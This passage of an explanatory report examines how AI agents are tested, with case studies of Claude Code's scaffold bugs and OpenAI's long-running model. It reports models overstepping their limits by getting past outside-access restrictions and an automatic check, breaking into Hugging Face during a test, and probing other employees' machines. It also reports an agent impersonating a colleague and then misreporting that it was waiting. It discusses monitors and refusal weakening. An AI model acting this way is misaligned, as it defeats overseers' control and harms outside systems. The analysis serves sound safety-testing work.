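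With thinking enabled, this is largely an integration flaw, because the model judges correctly when it sees all the pages together but fails when the scaffold presents them one after another. Without thinking, part of the flaw is latent. The models answered "stop" for 62% to 73% of the dangerous bookings but also for 38% to 44% of the harmless ones, so testing the models without the scaffold would have shown poor judgement.

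The scaffold's handling of memory may be part of the cause. It kept a text record of the agent's replies and actions, but only the two previous screenshots, and it did not pass earlier reasoning back to the model. By the time the agent confirmed a booking, the model's input may no longer have included a fact from an email or any earlier reasoning about it.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this explanation. They paused runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the final page and asked the agent whether to carry out the booking. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of dangerous tasks when the fact about the person was in the booking site's record, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact was in an email it had read several screens earlier.

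Lost context might also help explain why it matters so much where a warning appears. When the hazard was stated in the colleague's email, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with thinking turned off made the dangerous booking in 58.3% of runs. When the user quoted the colleague's sentence in the instruction, the rate was 14.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the channel through which the warning arrives. But the instruction presumably stays in the model's input throughout the task, while a screenshot of the email does not. Repeating the test with a scaffold that keeps every screenshot would help separate the two causes.

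The problem extends beyond safety. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the hazards with budget or entitlement limits, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on a screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with thinking. The rates for the original hazards were 82.3% and 52.6%. The agents seem to generally have trouble acting on facts from separate screens, so better refusal training alone may not fix the problem.

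Reminding DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screen for anything unsafe helped only partly. The share of runs in which it took the harmful action fell from 77.6% to 55.5% when it did not think first, and from 50.0% to 28.3% when it did.

### Why refusals weaken

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by adding the parts of a browser agent to GPT-4o one at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times each, and the model alone clearly refused in all 30 runs. Copying the user's goal into the system prompt reduced this to 28, having the model choose its actions step by step reduced it to 22, and adding a history of actions and web pages reduced it to 16. With so few requests, these numbers are only a rough guide to how much each part matters.

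Input length alone does not generally explain why refusals weaken when a model is given tools. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a long input distracts a model from the harmful request by placing a web page of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each chat request. Only one of their eight models, Google's Gemini 1.5, became noticeably less safe. The content of the context may matter more. The history that Chiang and colleagues added contained the agent's own earlier steps, which could make the next step look like a routine continuation.

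The large effects of system prompts show that framing matters, but most comparisons change the framing and the tools together. Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in their tool requests but not in their chat requests, so they cannot tell how much of the divergence comes from the tools themselves. Kumar and colleagues also added details, such as an email address, to some chat requests so that the browser agent could complete the task. When they gave the models simulated tools without the full browser scaffold, the models were about as safe as in chat.

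In chat, a refusal usually ends the attempt, but a scaffold may run the model again. Kumar and colleagues found runs in which the agent refused several times and then acted. If each call had an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful action, the chance of at least one in ten calls would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real calls are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates how a small risk can grow. Chiang and colleagues found fewer clear refusals when GPT-4o planned step by step (22 of 30) than when it planned all its actions at once (25 of 30).

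Where repeated calls are the cause, the scaffold could end the task at the first refusal. If the refusal and the harmful call come in the same response, the scaffold would also have to block the call. Repetition cannot explain the divergence that Gupta and colleagues measured, because they did not execute the calls or let the models continue.

When safety training is done mainly on chat, models may not carry their refusals over to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this by training their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, all without tools. In three models, calls for new harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 points, while the models still made at least 94.9% of the calls for harmless requests. Training on text can therefore carry over to tools, but the other four models lost much of their harmless tool use or produced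 broken output. Each model had only one training run, so the experiment does not show how reliably the method works.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same link inside their models. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the problem, and strengthening it is a crude fix.

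Training on tool use is a more direct remedy. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained small models to make a plan, check it for safety where necessary and then either act or call a refusal tool. In training, a judge model compared whole trajectories, so refusing at once could earn a higher reward than stopping after a harmful step. On a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, the training halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.18 to 0.09, and barely changed how often it refused harmless tasks. Microsoft's Phi-4 had been overcautious, and its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

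Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the safety check and the refusal tool without new training. Its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, but its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 0% to 19%. A scaffold can therefore strengthen refusals too, but the developer has to test its effect on ordinary work.

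## Faults in the software around Claude

A scaffold can also make a model worse at ordinary work. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful and careless. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code's own software. A company account quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?* stressed that the models had not become worse. The API, which other developers' software uses to access the models, had not become worse either. The faults also affected a toolkit for building agents on the same scaffold, and Claude Cowork, which runs on that toolkit.

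Benchmarking the models through the API would therefore have shown no decline. Anthropic had also tested the assembled product in several ways, but those tests missed two of the three faults.

### A lower default that the tests had measured correctly

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the agent slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" in the release notes.

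Users soon reported that the agent felt less intelligent. They could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7 and called it the wrong tradeoff. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), that day's reversal applied only to business customers and people who pay for the API or use a cloud platform. For subscribers to the individual Pro and Max plans, high effort became the default again on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only in the week of April 20, according to *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026*. The lower default lasted about seven weeks for Max subscribers.

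The tests had shown the loss of capability from this flaw. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it, and no coding benchmark measures that.

### How the caching bug erased the agent's reasons

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model's input includes the reasons for its earlier edits and tool calls. Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep a cache, a temporary store of work already done on the same input. They delete the cache after a period of inactivity, and the next message makes them process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of history pauses for an hour and the next message alone uses up a significant part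 of the user's allowance.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to return to an idle session. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to instruct the API to clear old reasoning from the next request only. But the code never switched the instruction off, so Claude Code sent it with every request for the rest of the session.

The instruction kept the reasoning from only one turn. Anthropic's documentation page *Context editing* explains that a turn in progress counts as that one turn. A tool result continues the current turn, but a new user message starts another. Suppose a programmer at the online shop asks Claude Code to speed up the checkout page.

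| Turn | What the programmer does | Earlier reasoning the model should have | Earlier reasoning it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a faster page, then leaves for two hours | None yet | None yet |
| 2 | Asks the agent to continue | None, after the planned clearing | None |
| 3 | Asks for tests of the new code | Turn 2 | None |
| 4 | Adds a request while the agent is still on turn 3 | Turns 2 and 3 | None |

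On turn 2, the agent might leave a slow function unchanged because it has worked out that the shop's mobile app depends on it. On turn 3, the model's input still contains the code and the earlier edits, but not that reason, so the agent may rewrite the function and break the app. Turn 4 is worse, because the model loses its reasoning about a task it has not finished. Users described the results as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

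Each clearing also changed the input, so the cache no longer matched it and the servers had to reprocess more of the history. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, so a change intended to save tokens probably increased token use.

### The checks that the bug passed

Before and after its release, the faulty code passed:

- several code reviews, by people and by automated tools
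- unit tests, which run small pieces of code separately
- end-to-end tests, which run the product through a whole task
- automated verification, which Anthropic does not describe further
- "dogfooding", in which staff use the product for their own work.

Anthropic says the bug was at the intersection of Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning. It is still a latent flaw in the scaffold, because Claude Code was supposed to send the instruction once and sent it repeatedly. Without running a model, a unit test could have moved the program's clock forward by an hour, sent three messages and checked that only the first carried the instruction.

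The fault would have been hard to see in a saved conversation, because the API clears reasoning on Anthropic's servers while the program on the user's computer keeps the full history. Logging what the scaffold sends is not enough to catch this kind of fault. According to the documentation, the API's response includes the number of turns it has cleared, so a tester could also check that number.

Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a better review could have stopped the bug before any test of the whole product. However, Anthropic already knew these changes were faulty, and it did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code. Opus 4.7 came out only on April 16, three weeks after the bug.

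### Why tests of the whole product missed it

The bug appeared only if a user left a session for more than an hour and then continued it. An automated test usually runs a task from start to finish without a break. Returning to a session after such a gap is common for some users, though Anthropic calls it a corner case. The bug stood out to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had 11 sessions open when he read Anthropic's account. He spends more time in old sessions than in new ones, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*.

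Staff also used a different version of the product than customers did. An internal-only experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds.

The lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active from March 26 to April 7, but they affected different groups of users. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame.

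The best outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files from real work, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code more often without studying it first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. However, her data could not identify the cause.

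In early April, Boris Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. He pointed instead to two deliberate changes, the lower effort setting and a mode in which the model decides how long to reason, and wrote that the team had evaluated both carefully. He did not mention the caching bug. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, after spending more than a week finding and confirming its cause. It credits users who sent examples that engineers could reproduce.

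### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The third fault was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. On April 16, Anthropic therefore told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

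During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. Cohere applied the same method to modules in its leave-one-out merges.

One of the broader evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The ablation traced the drop to the length limit, which Anthropic removed on April 20. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

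A small test would almost certainly miss an effect of this size. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes runs of Claude Code with a later model, Opus 5, on 45 coding tasks. The agent passed 34 to 37 tasks whether it ran with its normal tools, without its file-editing tools, without its command line or in a year-old release. The old release passed 34, or 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 86%. On 45 tasks, a 3-point drop is little more than one task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%, a tester would need roughly 3,000 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

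The 3% also comes from a single evaluation of one prompt line, so it does not measure the whole decline. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks in one company's work, so it is not comparable with the 3%.

Removing lines one at a time can miss some faults. Anthropic found that the length limit did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Ablation can reveal such a combination if removing either line stops the harm. But if two lines each cause the same harm, removing one of them may change nothing. Removing lines in pairs would help, but a prompt with 100 lines has 4,950 pairs. InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who found other instructions to be brief still in the prompt after April 20, and whose counter-instructions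 seemed to improve the output. One user's experience is weak evidence, but it gives Anthropic a reason to test those lines together.

### Three serving bugs in 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had described faults in a different part of the product, the serving software, which runs the models on Anthropic's computers and returns their output. The weights were unchanged, but some users received worse responses.

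From August 5, the first bug sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, a feature Anthropic was still preparing. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

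The second bug came from a wrong setting introduced on some servers on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the serving software picks one. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the options. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely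 wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The error could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It later concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a task. An error that misrouted 0.8% of requests could lower the score on a benchmark of single questions by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request failed. It would affect the score only if the test requests passed through the same routing as customers' requests.

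User complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It reversed the faulty server setting on September 2 and began correcting the routing on September 4. Engineers first saw the compiler bug in a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and later recognised the same pattern in complaints about Claude Opus 3. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

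Anthropic then promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, continuous tests on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Continuous tests might well have caught the routing error, but if they only sent requests to the API they would have missed the faults of 2026, because those were in the scaffold.

### How closely a test has to match real use

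Testing the assembled product helps only as far as the test matches real use. As with stress screening in electronics, a test has to trigger a flaw before anyone can detect it. If a flaw appears only after an idle hour and no test session includes one, running more of the same sessions or using better graders will not reveal it.

Suppose Claude Code succeeds in 80% of sessions, and the caching bug lowers this to 60% in sessions that a user resumes after an hour. If 1% of the test sessions include such a break, the overall success rate falls only from 80% to 79.8%. A tester would need more than 600,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If every test session includes the break, about 80 sessions with each version are enough, although both tests are at the same level of assembly.

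FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a daily test, prompted by Anthropic's 2025 report, that runs the latest public release on coding tasks. Testing the public release avoids the difference between internal and public builds, but the test will miss a bug like this one unless it also leaves sessions idle and then resumes them.

### The changes Anthropic promised in 2026

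In its April report, Anthropic promised to:

- have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code
- improve its automated code reviewer, give it access to more of the related code, and release the improved version to customers
- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep removing lines to measure their effects
- make prompt changes easier to review and audit
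- apply changes written for one model to that model only
- add a waiting period, broader evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable.

The broader evaluations address the length limit most directly. Restricting the change to its intended model would have helped too, since Anthropic wrote the limit for Opus 4.7 but also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A gradual release exposes fewer users to a fault, but it reveals the fault only if Anthropic can tell a real decline from ordinary variation in feedback, which it could not do at first in March. None of the promises mentions testing resumed sessions.

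Anthropic changed the effort setting again with Opus 4.8, making high effort the default in both Claude Code and the API, according to its *Claude Platform* release notes. Tests of the model and the product at their default settings now at least use the same effort level.

The promise about code review has become more important as people write less of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude wrote roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, and that Anthropic said nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. A reviewer who sees only one part of the code could easily miss another bug that depends on several parts.

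## A long-running OpenAI model in limited internal use

Anthropic's tests of Claude Code missed a fault because no test session included an idle hour. Tests can also miss a problem because they end too soon. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model acted outside its permitted limits in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

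According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), the company then paused access and built new tests and safeguards before restoring limited access.

### Two cases in which the model exceeded its limits

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked participants to submit results to a public code repository. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on the public submission.

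In the other case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. When an automatic check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check. It stated this purpose in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole trajectory would have had clear evidence.

The restrictions in the first case already had a weakness, but no earlier model had been persistent enough to find it. The model also broke an instruction that had applied from the start. Both flaws were latent, and a long enough test in a simulated environment could have revealed the model's flaw.

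### Acceptable steps in an unacceptable trajectory

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks for a $270 refund. The agent may pay up to $100 without approval, so it sends three refunds of $90. Each passes a check on single payments, but the agent has paid the full $270 without the staff approval it needed. A monitor can catch this only by adding up the payments for each order.

*TRACE* (2026) calls such evidence compositional, because no single step contains it. Evidence can also be delayed, as when an agent saves a wrong address and uses it 200 steps later, or sparse, as when a long, otherwise harmless record contains one revealing line.

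*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply and never checked whether its message had reached the right person.

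Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full and locate the first error that led to each failure. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run, long before its effects became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents fail, but it suggests that testers should examine the early steps of a run even when the visible problem comes at the end.

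### How small risks add up

If every step carries the same independent risk *p* of an unwanted act, the chance of at least one such act in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1% risk of an unwanted act, the chance of at least one is about 1% in a 10-step run, 10% in a 100-step run and 63% in a 1,000-step run. A developer who wants to keep the risk of a 1,000-step run below 1% needs a risk per step of about 0.001%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test steps without an unwanted act.

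If the steps were independent, those test steps could come from short runs. A hundred runs of 10 steps would have the same 63% chance of revealing the problem as one run of 1,000. Accumulation therefore explains why a developer needs many test steps, but not why the runs have to be long.

Tests have to be long because later steps depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's model needed about an hour to get past the restrictions in the first case. A 30-minute test would probably have missed the escape, however often the tester repeated it.

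The risk per step can also change as the model's input grows. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on models that accept one to two million tokens. At 100,000 tokens, performance had already fallen by more than 50% on both harmless and harmful tasks, and refusals shifted inconsistently. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. But an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes may become less likely to fail as it proceeds.

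The figure of 63% is only a baseline, because risk may also be concentrated in certain runs. An average risk of 0.1% per step means an average of one unwanted act per 1,000-step run. With that average, the share of runs containing an unwanted act could be as low as 0.1%, if one run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the others never do, or as high as 100%, if every run goes wrong exactly once.

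Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failing might be constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 80% would become 64%. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

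*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data cannot support this conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure each hour and the other half 50%. In the first hour, 25.5% of runs fail. Most of these are runs on hard tasks, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones, and only 17.4% of them fail in the second hour. The overall risk falls even though the risk in each task stays the same.

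Running each task several times helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao's estimates from one dataset suggest that, for five leading models, the risk of failure rises during a task, but they rely on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In a newer dataset, the result depends on how researchers obtained the human times. All these estimates concern failure to complete a task, and the risk of an unwanted act may follow a different pattern.

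A tester can look for such patterns. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends lengthening the runs in stages and recording the number of steps before the first violation. It also recommends reporting violations both per step and per run, because a system that looks safe on average can still produce a rare, catastrophic chain of actions.

### Turning incidents into tests

OpenAI used the failures it had observed to develop adversarial evaluations, which are tests designed to provoke unwanted behaviour. It also concluded that tests should resemble real use in the kinds of task and the length of the runs.

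The shop could do the same with the three refunds. It would save the customer's messages, the order and the agent's permissions. Then it would connect the agent to a simulated payment system and have it handle the request again. The agent would fail the test if it refunded more than $100 on one order without approval. The shop could also vary the amounts and wording, so that an agent could not pass by handling only the original case correctly. It could then use the test to screen every new version before anyone used it.

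Tests built from past incidents cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed. If the developer also trains the model on them, a better score may reflect a narrow improvement. OpenAI reports that improvements on its incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Comparing test results with real use is the right approach, but OpenAI published no figures.

The company also trained the model to remember instructions better and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session; the user then decides whether to continue. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 trajectories for testing monitors, measures whether a monitor steps in before harm becomes irreversible without stopping ordinary work too early.

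### Replaying the environments where the model had failed

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all of low severity.

In one of these missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The low rating may partly reflect that luck, as the monitor still missed a potentially disruptive action.

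OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay, because its output varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without harm may therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never tried anything. To tell these apart, a tester has to count the attempts and calculate the share that the safeguards caught. OpenAI published neither number, nor the false-alarm rate. Even if the safeguards had faced 20 independent attempts and missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could have been as high as 14%.

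The replay also used environments that OpenAI had selected because the model had failed in them, so it can't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work or reveal unknown faults. Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 from a broader sample of past conversations. They developed this method because most prepared tests cover too little, do not represent real use and are recognisable as tests. But OpenAI considers prepared tests better for severe problems that are too rare to appear in such a sample.

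All the evidence about the long-running model comes from OpenAI, which chose the examples, built the safeguards and rated the failures. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It did not publish the number of users or sessions in that period, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this evidence is.

### Limited use as a level of testing

Limited internal use falls between a test of the scaffold and full deployment. The tasks and connected systems are real, but there are few users, and the developer monitors the model and can pause access or return to an earlier version. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes the wider practice of staged deployment, in which a developer might start with a small group of internal testers and check the results before admitting more users. OpenAI's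 *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o also limited the number of users, but those users were from the public.

Having few users limits the harm, but also slows the discovery of rare flaws. Suppose 20 employees each run five sessions a day. A flaw that appears in one session in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing within ten days and about a 95% chance within 30. Employees may also use the model differently from customers, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code.

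OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system adds 20% to the computation it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Pausing a model prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public benchmark submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35.

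### The objection to testing by deployment

Testing a model by deploying it exposes people to the flaws the developer hopes to find. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may release harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company seemed to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding back a release.

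*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and argues that nobody should run an experiment that could plausibly kill everyone just to find out whether it does. It also argues that a company that wants to build a system with that risk should first have to show that it is safe.

These critics were responding to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI argues that theory alone cannot predict every problem, and that gradual progress lets developers learn from each system before building the next. For models with unacceptable risks, it proposes testing them in secure settings, constraining their environments, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools the models developed instead of the models themselves.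 Its account of the long-running model says that limited use revealed the problems before more people had access.

That experience is a good argument for limited use before a wide release. It is a much weaker answer to the MIRI essay, since OpenAI could learn from these failures only because they were small enough to survive. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release changes little. The long-running model was far more persistent than its predecessors, so their failure to get past the same restrictions gave little assurance that it would fail too.

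### Tests that reached outside systems

Testing can harm outsiders before a model is deployed. On July 21, the day after it described the long-running model, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions. OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

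OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitors on. ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the point when the original breach occurred. OpenAI ran this replay itself, too, but the incident received some outside scrutiny. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the models' behaviour.

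An alert helps only if someone acts on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool warned OpenAI in June about agents moving around its network, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In September, the monitors flagged another escape after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

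The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. It plans to open formal proceedings as early as December 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. In the United States, a bill introduced in July cites the Hugging Face breach, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that it would require companies to report only incidents outside structured testing.

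## Self-driving software tested alone, in simulation and on the road

Testing a self-driving car on a public road exposes other people to the failures the test is meant to find. Developers have long faced this problem, which is similar to the one OpenAI had with its long-running model. They usually test the driving software alone on recorded data first, then connect it to a simulated car, then move to a private track and finally drive on public roads. Researchers have measured how well results from one step predict results at the next, but few have done this for language-model agents.

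### Recorded images and a simulated road

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) compared testing neural networks alone with testing them in simulation. The networks receive images from a car's front camera and output a steering angle.

To test a network alone, the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of images and compared each output with the correct steering angle. The network passed if its average error was below 2.5°. They then connected the same network to a simulated car. When the network steered left, the car moved left, and the next image showed the road from the new position. Engineers call this a closed loop because each output changes the next input. In this test, the network passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane.

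Two networks each drove a simulated car through 50 scenarios, which varied the road, weather and traffic. When tested on fixed images, the networks failed in 48 of the 100 cases, and the car strayed too far in all 48. But the car also strayed too far in 39 of the 52 cases that the networks passed on fixed images.

A larger study by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, used three networks and 90 scenarios.

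| Network | Failed alone, then failed in the simulator | Passed alone, then failed in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 of 37 | 40 of 53 |
| Chauffeur | 15 of 15 | 57 of 75 |
| Komanda | 23 of 24 | 53 of 66 |
| Total | 74 of 76 (97%) | 150 of 194 (77%) |

The two exceptions in the first column were close to both limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have strayed further on a longer road.

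### How small steering errors add up

In one scenario, the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the simulated car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A car travels at 10 metres per second, and its network adjusts the direction once per metre. Each adjustment turns the car 0.1° too far to the left. On fixed images, the average error is 0.1°, far below the limit of 2.5°. In a closed loop, the car is pointing 0.1° off course after one metre, 0.2° after two, and so on. If the network never corrects the drift, the distance from the centre after *n* metres is about

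0.00175 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 metres

| Time | Direction off by | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1° | 0.10 m |
| 2 seconds | 2° | 0.37 m |
| 3 seconds | 3° | 0.81 m |
| 4 seconds | 4° | 1.43 m |

The car crosses the one-metre limit after 3.4 seconds. If the errors were 1° and alternated between left and right, the average error would be ten times as large, but the car would be only about 30 centimetres off by then. The average leaves out the direction of each error, which determines whether the errors accumulate or cancel out.

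A real network can often detect that the car has drifted and steer it back. But if it was trained mainly on images taken near the centre of the lane, it may do worse the further the car drifts. Testing it on more images from the centre would not reveal this.

### What a pass or a failure on the cheap test is worth

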